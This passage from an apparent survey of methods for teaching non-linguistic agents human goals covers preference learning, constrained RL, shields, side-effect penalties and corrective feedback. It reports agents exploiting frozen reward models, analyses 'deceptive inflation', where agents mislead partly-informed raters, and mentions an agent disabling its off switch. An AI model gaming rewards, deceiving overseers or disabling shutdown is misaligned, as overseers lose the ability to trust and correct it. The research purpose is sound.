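Starting with human words doesn't solve this. Suppose the robots learn "left" and "right" from people and then practise together, rewarded only for deliveries. One robot might begin to say "left" whenever the other should wait, as well as when the left aisle is free. If the other robot adapts, deliveries continue, so the reward doesn't correct the change. After many such changes, the robots could still be using English words, but an overseer who assumed the words had their usual meanings would misunderstand the robots.

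The Playroom agents avoided most of this drift, although they also gave each other instructions during training. The researchers rewarded only the agent carrying out an instruction and trained the agent giving it to copy people. The instruction-giving agent used common words about as often as people did in the same situations. Agents that keep learning from each other would need to keep copying people as well. The agent that Sutton has in mind never stops learning, so someone would have to supply human examples for as long as it ran.

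## What can an agent learn from people comparing its behaviour?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent using a person's choices between its attempts. The person only has to pick the better attempt, so the agent does not need to understand human language. People can make such choices even when they can't specify a reward. In the BASALT competitions, judges could tell which of two waterfalls was more scenic, although nobody had managed to write a reward for scenery. The judges' choices were used only to rank finished agents.

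### From clips to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this work for simulated robots and Atari video games. Their system runs four processes side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment while the system records it.
2. The system shows a person two clips, each one to two seconds long. She picks the better one, calls it a tie, or says she can't tell, in which case the system discards the pair.
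3. A reward model, the network that predicts the reward people would give, adjusts its scores to fit all the choices so far.
4. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores in place of a written reward. Its behaviour changes, which produces new clips to compare.

The reward model scores each moment in a clip and adds up the scores. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns two totals into a prediction:

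P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips. If they are 3 and 1, then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) is about 2.7, so the probability that the person picks clip 1 is 20.1 / 22.8, or 0.88. This is the same model as the noisily rational demonstrator, applied to choices between clips instead of actions. If the person picks clip 1, training barely changes the scores. If she picks clip 2, which had a predicted probability of only 0.12, training lowers the score of clip 1 and raises that of clip 2.

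The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals. Totals of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88, so the system rescales the scores before the agent uses them. The researchers assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which lowers the prediction from 0.88 to 0.84 and reduces the effect of a careless click.

With 700 comparisons per task, the agents did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. For seven Atari games, Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 comparisons per game. Most answers took three to five seconds, so each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of a person's time, and the raters judged less than 1% of what the agent did. The raters read a short English description of each task, but the agent never received it. The researchers also blacked out the game score and hid the signal that an attempt had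 ended, because both would have given the agent information about its task.

Researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward function, using 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They made the comparisons themselves, so the result doesn't show how well an untrained rater would have done.

Results varied by game. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the agent improved but never matched one trained on the game score, even when a program replaced the people and answered every question correctly. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on people's choices did better than one trained on the score with a standard algorithm. An untrained agent rarely passes another car,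 but raters gave credit for any progress towards passing one.

### Why people have to keep answering

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong without trying to score, so the same volley went on and on. The reward model had learned only part of what mattered, and nobody was comparing the new clips that would have revealed the problem.

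In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), agents first copied an expert's play and then trained on comparisons. In two of the nine games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone achieved nothing, because an agent that explores at random almost never does anything worth preferring. When agents started from demonstrations, about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven games. Demonstrations also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

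Ibarz and colleagues then froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes in the reward models, so their predicted reward kept rising while their game scores collapsed. This happened even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. The researchers found lasting exploitation only when they froze the model. In normal training, people would have seen this behaviour in the clips and chosen against it.

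An agent that never stops learning, like the one Sutton plans, would be training on a fixed reward model once people stopped comparing its behaviour.

Raters can also teach the wrong thing while they are present. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not penalise dying, and the agent became passive.

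### Marking moments within one run

Two five-minute sessions in the Playhouse, the simulated house where MIA learned to follow instructions, are harder to compare than two clips of Pong because they can involve different rooms, requests and conversations. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues therefore asked people to watch a single session and mark the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake (*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). If the instruction was to put a tissue roll on the bathtub, a rater might mark picking up the roll as progress and dropping it on the floor as a mistake. People made about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 sessions.

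Each mark counts as a comparison between two moments. A progress mark means that the rater prefers the situation after it to the situation before it, and a mistake mark means the opposite. The reward model learns a utility U that fits these preferences, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and the agent's reward is the change in utility at each step:

r_t = U(x_{t+1}) − U(x_t)

Here x_t is everything observed up to step t. Suppose U rises from 1 to 2 when the agent picks up the roll and falls back to 1 when the agent drops the roll. The agent gains a point and then loses it, so it can't accumulate reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the roll.

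The researchers started with the agent trained by imitation and trained it further on both recordings and predicted reward. People who gave the resulting agent live instructions judged it successful 89% of the time, 93% of the rate that people achieved in the same role. It succeeded about twice as often as the imitation agent on a test of placing one object next to another. The researchers also trained agents on rewards written in code for six such tests. Those agents did well on the tests but struggled when people gave the instructions, so the marks contained information about ordinary requests that was missing from the code.

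In a smaller experiment, the team repeated the cycle for one kind of instruction, building a tower. People marked the first agent's attempts, the researchers trained a better agent, and people marked its attempts too. The agent from the second round scored better than human players.

People can mark an agent's behaviour as progress or a mistake without using words, although the agents that Abramson and colleagues trained did follow typed instructions. A more serious limitation is that people mark what looks like progress at the time. For example, a warehouse robot may have to carry a crate away from the dock to free a jammed aisle. If raters often mark this as a mistake, the robot may leave the aisle jammed. Abramson and colleagues warn of this short-sightedness and note that a reward model gives useful scores only for behaviour similar to what people have already judged.

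### Asking about behaviour that hasn't happened

In all of these experiments, people judged things that had already happened. To teach the warehouse robot that a blocked fire door is bad, the overseers would have to wait until it blocked one. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), by Siddharth Reddy and colleagues, introduced ReQueST, a method in which people judge imagined behaviour instead. The original experiments used simple two-dimensional tasks and simulated answers.

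Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried it with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent had to collect three apples in an arena without walls, where it could fall off the edge.

1. Twenty contractors explored the arena for a total of 160 hours, trying to stay on it. From their recordings, a network learned to predict what the agent would see after any series of movements, so it could serve as a simulator.
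2. The network generated 500 short videos of random behaviour. For each one, a contractor drew a curve between −1 and 1 to show how good each moment was, and a reward model learned from the curves.
3. The system searched for imagined videos that the reward model scored especially high or low, and a contractor drew curves for 200 of these. If a high-scoring video showed the agent doing something bad, the curve corrected the reward model before a real agent could exploit the error.
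4. The researchers put the agent in the actual arena. It planned by imagining many possible series of movements and choosing the one with the highest predicted reward.

Drawing the curves took ten hours. The agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by standard reinforcement learning ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST reduced unsafe behaviour during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and the falls that remained were all mistakes by contractors exploring the arena. When the researchers deleted every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process, the agent still learned to avoid the edge about as well as before.

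The kind of feedback made a large difference. When contractors could only label moments "good", "unsafe" or "neutral", the agent barely ate one apple, because it ate an apple in only about 10 of the 500 random videos. Even with the curves, the researchers had to write an extra reward for eating. The curves showed how close the agent was to an apple, so without the extra reward, the agent's best plan would have been to walk up to one and stand there.

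This approach helps with the fire door because a simulated warehouse that never has a fire can still produce an imagined video of pallets against the door, and a rater who knows about fires can mark it down. But she has to recognise the danger in the video. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers give little warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor looks safe until it opens its grip. They also expect that future systems may find harmful behaviour that people can't recognise at all.

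### Asking fewer questions

Overseers can save time by choosing better questions or by training a reward model that needs fewer answers. Attempts to choose better questions have had mixed results. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from this method and went back to random pairs. Reddy and colleagues tested four ways of generating questions, and which ones helped depended on the task and on how much data they already had.

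Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, reduced the number of comparisons needed by reusing what an agent had already learned. Their agent had learned to imitate people from 9,875 hours of the video game Bleeding Edge, using screen images and controller inputs but no text. Players begin each match near three launch pads, and the researchers wanted the agent always to use a particular one. They built the reward model on top of the agent's network. After about 100 comparisons, it correctly predicted more than 90% of the preferences in new pairs. A reward model that used a random, untrained image encoder did worse at every number of comparisons.

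The researchers estimate that a person could make a hundred comparisons in less than an hour, but in the experiment a program gave the answers, without error. The agent also knew the launch pads well from the recordings. If the warehouse robot treats a fire door like any other part of a wall, its network may not represent the difference that the overseers care about, and they would probably need many more comparisons to teach it.

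The agent learned to use the left pad reliably, but after a day of training on the same kind of feedback, it reached the right pad only about 40% of the time. Half the starting points were on the right, and from there it almost never went to the right pad, so the reward model had hardly any good attempts to reward. The researchers solved this by first having the agent copy the 20% of its earlier runs that the reward model scored highest.

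### How little one answer says

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and less if the reward model can already predict the answer. For the clips with scores of 3 and 1, the answer carries about half a bit on average. All 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game contain at most 5,500 bits, about as much as 700 characters of text at eight bits each. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person provides a few hundred bits per hour. The reward model has to infer everything else from patterns in the images.

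The rater also can't give her reasons. Suppose that in one clip the warehouse robot uses aisle 2 and leaves the fire door clear, and in the other it uses aisle 3 and puts a pallet against the door. She picks the first clip because of the door, but her choice fits a preference for aisle 2 just as well. To tell these reasons apart, the system has to show her clips that differ only in whether the door is blocked, and it may lack the information to single out the door.

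A choice also doesn't show directly how much better one clip is. As Ibarz and colleagues note, rewards of 10 and 11 lead to the same answer as rewards of 10 and 100. The formula can estimate a small difference from inconsistent answers, since someone who chooses the first clip 88% of the time behaves as though it were worth 2 points more. If she chooses it every time, her answers show only that the difference is large. An overseer who always prefers a clear door therefore hasn't shown whether keeping it clear is worth ten crates or ten thousand. Other comparisons could narrow this down, for example between a blocked door with many crates delivered and a clear door with few.

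Short clips also leave out what happened before them. Christiano and colleagues told raters to judge only what happened in the clip, not how the agent got into that situation. A rater who follows this instruction can't enforce the rule that robots must circle the aisles in one direction all shift, because a two-second clip doesn't show which way the robot set out.

### When the rater sees only part of what happened

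The original rewards for Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks included a penalty for using too much force at the joints. The researchers removed it to make the experiment fair, because raters can't see force in a video. The same limitation is a problem for an overseer who judges a robot from video and cares whether it crushes the contents of a crate.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when raters see only part of the behaviour they compare. In the paper's model, the rater forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers the run that seems better given that belief. The standard method assumes that she saw everything, so it learns how good each run looks to her, and training favours the policy that looks best.

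Suppose the warehouse camera shows the dock but not the fire door. A careful robot delivers ten crates in a shift and keeps the door clear. A careless one delivers twelve by stacking pallets against the door. The overseer would deduct six points for this if she knew, so the careful run is really worth 10 and the careless run 6. She can't see the door, so in both cases she assumes a 10% chance that it is blocked and deducts 0.6 points. The careful run then looks worth 9.4 and the careless one 11.4, so training favours blocking the door. She would prefer the careful run only if seeing twelve crates delivered made her at least 44% sure that the door was blocked.

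Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The learned policy looks better to the rater than the truly best policy does, and she overestimates its results by more. They also describe overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to correct the rater's underestimate. If the overseer suspects that crates arrive damaged, the robot might learn to turn each one slowly in front of the camera and so deliver fewer.

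They proved that at least one of these faults must appear if each situation looks the same to the rater every time, and training favours a policy that isn't truly best while ruling out the one that is. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more answers from the same camera wouldn't help. It also doesn't require the agent to know that a rater exists. An agent without language can learn to mislead people simply because misleading behaviour earned more reward.

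If the designers know exactly what the rater would believe after each view, they can correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this in two small simulated examples about installing software, one of which involved hiding error messages. In all four cases they tried, the standard method learned a worse policy than it could have. The corrected method found the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, hiding errors still looked attractive. A successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so her choices could reveal only the average value of the two cases, however much feedback she gave. Outside small examples, the designers would also have to work out what a rater believes about everything she can't see.

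A second camera would solve the problem of the fire door, but no one can watch every view of hundreds of robots for a whole shift. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgements that take little effort with a few made after a full inspection. In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people first use reward modelling to train other agents to help the rater with smaller evaluation tasks. In the warehouse, one helper might search a day's recordings for every moment when something stood near an exit. An overseer could quickly check a sample of its results, then use the clips to compare two whole shifts. Reddy and colleagues suggested using ReQueST within such a scheme when people can't judge the behaviour by themselves, but left this to future work.

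A helper without language can't write a report or explain why it chose a clip, but it can find, count and replay things, which may be enough for a fire door. The helper also learns from people's judgements of its work, so if the overseer checks only the clips it shows her, it may learn to leave out whatever makes its search look worse. She would have to search some of the recordings herself to notice what was missing.

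## How can the agent be told what not to do?

An overseer can give a low score to a recording that shows pallets against the fire door, but training turns that score into a penalty that other rewards can outweigh. If the robot earns 1 point for each crate it brings in and loses 5 for blocking the door, it will block the door whenever doing so lets it bring in at least six more crates. A hard limit would forbid blocking the door no matter how many more crates the robot could bring in.

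### A limit on cost

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the prohibition separate from the reward. The overseers write a cost function, for example one unit for every minute that something blocks the door, and set a limit d. Training then has to solve this problem:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the policy's expected total reward and C(π) is its expected total cost.

A common way to enforce the limit is to train the agent on reward minus λ times cost, where λ is a weight called a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm raises λ while the agent's cost is over the limit and lowers it while the cost is under. In the example from the discussion of rewards, one plan delivers six crates a day and never blocks the door, and the other delivers ten and blocks it for eight minutes. Suppose the limit is five minutes a day on average. If λ is below half a point per minute, the ten-crate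 plan scores higher, so the robot exceeds the limit and λ goes up. If λ is above that, the six-crate plan scores higher and λ comes down. At half a point the plans score the same, and the best policy within the limit uses the ten-crate plan on five days out of eight. It delivers 8.5 crates a day and blocks the door for five minutes a day on average.

Limiting the average has an advantage over a fixed penalty, because the overseers did not have to decide how many crates a blocked exit is worth. But the robot still blocks the exit for eight minutes on most days, and anyone who needs the door during those minutes can't use it, whatever the average is. Even an average limit of one minute a day would allow a ninety-minute blockage every three months.

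A limit of zero makes the rule a hard one, as Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) explain in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Costs can't be negative, so their average is zero only if the robot never incurs any. But every route past the door carries some tiny chance that a crate will fall off, so a limit of zero may rule out every useful route. λ also rises only in response to violations, so the robot has to block the door several times before training stops it. This is harmless in a simulator, but an agent that keeps learning at work, as Sutton plans, would be blocking real doors.

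### Checking each action before it happens

A shield is a separate program that checks the agent's actions and blocks forbidden ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe.

The shield has to look ahead, because a loaded robot one metre from the fire door may be unable to stop in time. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a situation as safe if the agent can avoid the forbidden condition forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that keep the agent in safe situations, so it might stop the robot from speeding up while it is still four metres from the door.

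Telling an agent what not to do now takes very little work in a simulator. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates a mathematical model of a small grid world with a single command, so the user doesn't have to write or read the model. The user states the forbidden condition as a formula, much like the temporal logic formulas for goals. In a world with slippery ground next to lava, the formula stands for the lowest achievable probability of ever ending up in the lava, and a threshold sets how much risk the shield allows. In another world, where an adversary chases the agent, the tool computes the shield for the adversary's worst possible moves, so the agent doesn't have to get caught to learn to escape. The tool computes each shield once, before training starts.

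Shields suit an agent without language because the agent doesn't have to understand the rule, or even have learned that the door exists. They also work from the first step of training. But they need a detector for a blocked door, just as the temporal logic formulas did, and the 2017 method assumes that a model of the environment already exists. No code fully describes how pallets, lorries and people behave in a real warehouse. If the model omits that stacked pallets can topple, the shield will let the robot build a stack beside the door. A general agent will also go to places that nobody has modelled. People can block forbidden actions themselves during training, but only while they are watching.

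### Learning the rule from what people avoid

Overseers who can't write a rule down may still follow it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) presents a way to recover such rules from recordings of people's behavior. Designers write the easy part of the reward, such as a reward for short trips, and the method looks only for prohibitions that would explain why people don't take the most rewarding route, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the whole reward.

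Suppose two routes lead to the dock, and the shorter one passes the fire door. A noisily rational driver who cared only about keeping trips short would take the shorter route 90% of the time. The overseer takes the longer route five times in a row. The probability of this is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, if there is no rule, and 1 if a rule forbids the shorter route. In general, the method picks the rule that forbids the largest share of the routes people would otherwise have taken, but none that they did take.

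Scobee and Sastry's method starts with no rules and adds one at a time, each forbidding a single place, action or feature. It stops when another rule would barely improve the fit to the demonstrations. This keeps it from choosing the rule that fits best, "never do anything the demonstrator didn't do", which would make the robot useless.

In one test of this method, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The reward came from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method found the obstacle but also marked three empty squares as forbidden. In a simulated test, it missed a forbidden diagonal move because hardly anyone heading for the goal would make that move even if it were allowed.

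The method can learn a rule only if every recording obeys it. If even one recording shows someone leaving a trolley by the fire door for a minute, the method cannot learn "never block the door". *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the approach to environments where chance plays a part and also estimates how much risk the demonstrator accepts.

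Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of possible rules with a neural network that labels actions in each situation as allowed or forbidden. Their method therefore works with continuous movement and needs no model of the environment. In one test, an agent was supposed to drive round a track and earned 3 points each time it drove onto a marked tile. It learned to move back and forth on one tile instead. It stopped when given constraints learned from an expert that drove round the track. In two other tests, simulated walking robots learned to stay out of an area behind their starting point, although running backwards was easier than running forwards. They earned about as much reward as the expert.

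The researchers then gave the constraints from one of these robots, a four-legged "ant", to a robot with a different body and to an ant with two disabled legs. Both performed as well as the expert. Constraints from an adapted imitation method had done equally well on the original robots, but they forbade too much on the new ones. The new robots never broke the real rule, but they earned less reward than robots that ignored it. Overseers who tested a learned rule only on the robot that learned it could miss this kind of error.

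These hidden rules were much simpler than "keep the exits clear". The method also can't distinguish what people are forbidden to do from what they are physically unable to do. Scobee and Sastry count both a speed limit and a weak engine as constraints, since neither appears in the general model of driving.

Anwar and colleagues illustrate the value of learned constraints with a cartoon in which an expert takes the longer of two bridges because a lion is on the shorter one. The simulator contains no lion, but an agent that learns from the expert still avoids the shorter bridge. The agent has no way of knowing what to do if the lion moves to the longer bridge.

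### Penalising side effects

So far, somebody has had to know the rule, if only by habit. A side-effect penalty is meant to cover the damage nobody thought of. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

r − β × d(current situation, baseline)

Here r is the ordinary reward, d measures how far the agent has moved the world from some baseline, and β sets how heavily that change is penalised. The method uses a penalty rather than a hard limit because some jobs require irreversible changes. For example, an agent making an omelette must break eggs, whereas one crossing a room can walk round a vase.

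A simple choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But this gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability instead measures how many situations the agent has put out of reach:

d = average over all situations s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

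Suppose two glass jars stand in the warehouse robot's path, and the only thing that varies is which jars are intact. There are four situations: both intact, only the left, only the right, and neither. At first the robot can reach all four, since it can break either jar, both, or neither. If it breaks the left jar, it can no longer reach the two situations in which that jar is intact, so d is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of the four, so d is 0.75. With β at 4, the penalties are 2 and 3 points, so the robot does better to take a detour that loses 1 point, even though nobody told it about glass.

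Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, uses a set of extra goals in place of situations:

d = average over the extra goals of |V(baseline) − V(current)|

V is the most reward the agent could still earn by pursuing a given goal. The goals can be arbitrary. Suppose they are to put the left jar on the bench, to put the right jar on the bench, and to reach the charging bay, each worth 1 point. Breaking the left jar reduces V for the first goal from 1 to 0 and doesn't affect the others, so d is 1/3.

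This measure penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent that could disable its own off switch. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses, but left it alone if the penalty also counted gains.

The baseline that the agent compares the world with matters as much as how it measures the difference. When the agent compared the world with its starting state, it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it, because eating is irreversible. When it compared the world with one in which it had never acted, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and in many versions put the vase back on the belt to break. Both problems disappeared when the agent compared the effects of each action with the effects of doing nothing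 at that step. This baseline still fails if doing nothing is dangerous. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it.

The experiments used tiny grid worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues tuned β separately for each one by measuring how well the agent satisfied the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. Overseers who could measure this for every job wouldn't need the penalty. So the results show that a good setting exists, but not that overseers would find it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting the strength of the penalty while the agent works, with a guaranteed limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. An agent could stay within that limit and still cause a single disaster.

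### Results in SafeLife

The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of situations, which is possible only in the smallest worlds. SafeLife is a harder test than the earlier grid worlds because its levels are random and each offers many opportunities for side effects instead of one. The levels are based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid come to life or die depending on their neighbours. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes how the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by coming close, and how the damage then spreads unpredictably.

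*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the benchmark and reported that agents trained only on the reward did their tasks well but caused large side effects. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. A single randomly generated extra goal was enough for the agent to complete its task and avoid many of the side effects, with a modest loss in performance. They found this surprising because the goal was unrelated to what the designers wanted. A plausible explanation is that chaos in SafeLife makes almost any goal harder to achieve.

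Relative reachability works less well in the warehouse. Its simplest version gives no penalty for leaving a crate in front of the fire door, because the crate is easy to move. Versions that also count delay would give a small penalty. Blocking the door is harmful because people can't get out, but these penalties measure what the agent can still do. The robot can't undo loading a crate onto a lorry that then drives away, so the penalty discourages it from doing its job more than from blocking the exit.

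### Useful change and the evidence people leave behind

Side-effect penalties can discourage useful changes as well as damage, since most useful work changes something. In the omelette example, a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs. But if the designers forget to reward a useful change, there is no reward to outweigh its penalty.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) tested agents that were penalized for side effects. In the test, a toy train stops unless the robot puts in a new battery, and using up the battery is irreversible. When the reward was only for reaching a door, the agents let the train stop. Even when the reward also covered the train, they replaced the battery only if the penalty was small.

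Turner and colleagues reasonably answer that an agent that avoids damage lets its designers correct the reward later. The overseers can ask for a battery tomorrow, but they can't restore a broken vase. The argument is persuasive as long as someone notices what the robot failed to do and nothing urgent depended on that task.

It would be better for the agent to find out which changes people want. Shah and colleagues observe that a building where people have worked already reflects their preferences. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a spotless carpet beside a paved path. People must have walked around the carpet, so a robot should avoid it too, even though it never saw them do so.

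Their method infers a reward from a single observation of the building, s₀:

P(s₀ | reward) = sum, over every past that ends in s₀, of P(that past | reward)

For each possible reward, the method works out how a noisily rational person would probably have acted before the robot arrived, and how likely those actions were to leave things as they are now. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room would be unlikely if the person didn't mind breaking it. The robot then acts on a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the one its designers wrote.

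In the train test, the robot saw a running train and one missing battery, inferred that somebody wanted the train to run, and replaced the battery. It also harvested apples without any written reward, because it found apples in a basket. In another test, an agent with a crude penalty for any change immediately broke a toy train to keep it from moving, while the robot using this method left the train alone. Shah and colleagues aren't sure that a robot should take on jobs such as harvesting apples, since it might do them instead of the job it was given.

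The method failed when the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken. An intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot walked through it. The robot avoided the vase when it didn't know where she had started, because some of the routes it considered she might have taken would have broken the vase.

For the fire door, the way people have left the warehouse may be the most promising source of information that needs no words. In a crowded warehouse, people put pallets against every other stretch of wall, so the one stretch that stays empty is good evidence of a rule. This only works if people have used the building. If a program stocked the simulated warehouse at random, the floor by the door is empty by chance. And if careless staff have left pallets by the door for a month, the robot will learn that this is acceptable.

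Shah and colleagues' robot also started with a full description of how its small world worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced that description with learned networks that simulate people's actions backwards in time. From a single state produced by a skilled policy, the agent could reproduce a particular skill in a simulated robot. This method suits an agent that has learned how the world works by acting in it, but reproducing one skill is much simpler than inferring the rules of a building.

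### Which methods need human concepts

A cost function and a shield both need a definition of "blocked exit", and a shield also needs someone to model everything that could lead to one. These two methods are the best choice for rules that designers can define precisely, such as a maximum speed near people.

When an agent learns from what people avoid or leave untouched, nobody has to define the rule. But the agent must still be able to observe and represent the difference between what is allowed and what isn't. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the designers supplied features such as the number of broken vases. A robot whose network treats a fire door as ordinary wall would have no comparable feature to learn from.

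Side-effect penalties need the fewest human concepts, so they treat a stack of scrap cardboard much like the only copy of the stock records. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some situations more heavily and learning the weights from human feedback, such as comparisons between clips. The penalty would then reflect people's priorities, but these are difficult to convey without words. The researchers expect that a built-in penalty would still be more reliable than oversight alone, because they doubt how well an agent could learn a general habit of avoiding side effects from the limited range of situations in which people supervise it.

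## How are mistakes corrected, and how far does a correction spread?

Even with a good reward and sensible limits, the warehouse robot will sometimes do the wrong thing in front of its overseers. An overseer can signal approval or disapproval while the robot works, push it and take over its controls, or block an action she sees coming. She can also review the recording after the shift and retrain the robot on what it should have done. Any of these corrections may fix the immediate mistake, but how much else a correction fixes depends on what the robot learns from it.

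### Praise and blame

TAMER, a method that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, lets a person train an agent by praising and scolding it as it acts. The agent learns to predict the feedback each action would get in the current situation, then takes the action with the best predicted feedback, without planning further ahead. If it instead treated praise as an ordinary reward and maximised the total, it might keep repeating a loop of actions that had earned praise.

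This assumes that an action deserves the same feedback whenever it occurs. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested the assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones.

1. Participants learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them by a roundabout route, and good dogs took the shortest route that avoided them.
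2. Participants watched their dog behave this way for two runs and rated every step on a scale from −50 to 50.
3. On the third run, every dog took the roundabout route.

The first step of the third run was therefore the same for everyone. On average, people gave that step +9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright, and −10.8 if it had been good. They were judging the step relative to the dog's current skill.

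MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as an advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the expected future reward after taking action a in situation s, and V is the expected future reward from the agent's usual behaviour there. The advantage, Q − V, therefore compares an action with the agent's current habits, whereas in the model of the noisily rational demonstrator it compared an action with the best one available. Suppose three routes are worth 2, 5 and 8 points. The second route has an advantage of +3 if the robot always takes the first, and −3 if it always takes the third. Once the second becomes its habit, the advantage is zero, so praise fades as the robot learns. The dog experiment fits this model only roughly, because people marked down an alright dog for taking the roundabout route again, even though repeating a habit has an advantage of zero.

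The researchers' algorithm, COACH, uses feedback to change the policy directly. Praise makes recent actions more likely and blame makes them less so. COACH allows for people's reaction time by applying the feedback to what the agent was doing about a fifth of a second earlier. One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that built on earlier lessons.

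In one test, rewarding the TAMER robot for a correct action even made it stop that action. The trainer had used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still near a ball, and had also taught it to drive forward near a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. One reward was less than the robot had predicted, so its estimate for staying fell below its estimate for driving. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

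In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can perform worse than it should even when feedback matches the advantage, and proved that a modified version converges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted COACH to agents that learn from raw images in Minecraft.

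### Pushes

Praise tells the robot that it is doing well or badly, while a push also shows a direction. Most robots that work near people give way to a push and then return to their planned path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, extending work that Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues presented in 2017, argue that a robot should treat a deliberate push as evidence that its plan was wrong. They assume that the person has this reward in mind:

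reward = θ · φ − λ × (force applied)²

φ is a list of measured features, such as the tilt of a coffee mug and its height above the table. θ gives the weight of each feature, which only the person knows. The last term is the cost of her own effort. She would rather not push at all, so if she does, the robot can infer that its plan was bad enough to be worth the trouble. It adjusts its estimate of θ and replans the rest of the movement. If she pushes the mug closer to one table, the robot will also carry it closer to the next table.

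However, people can't push a jointed arm precisely, so someone who pushes the mug down may also tilt it, and the robot could conclude that she likes it tilted. Losey and colleagues therefore added a rule that the robot learns only about the single feature that best matches the push. In their user studies, people were able to teach a robot arm mid-task, and they preferred it to one that didn't learn from pushes. Under this rule, though, someone who wants to change both height and tilt has to push more than once.

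### Blocked actions

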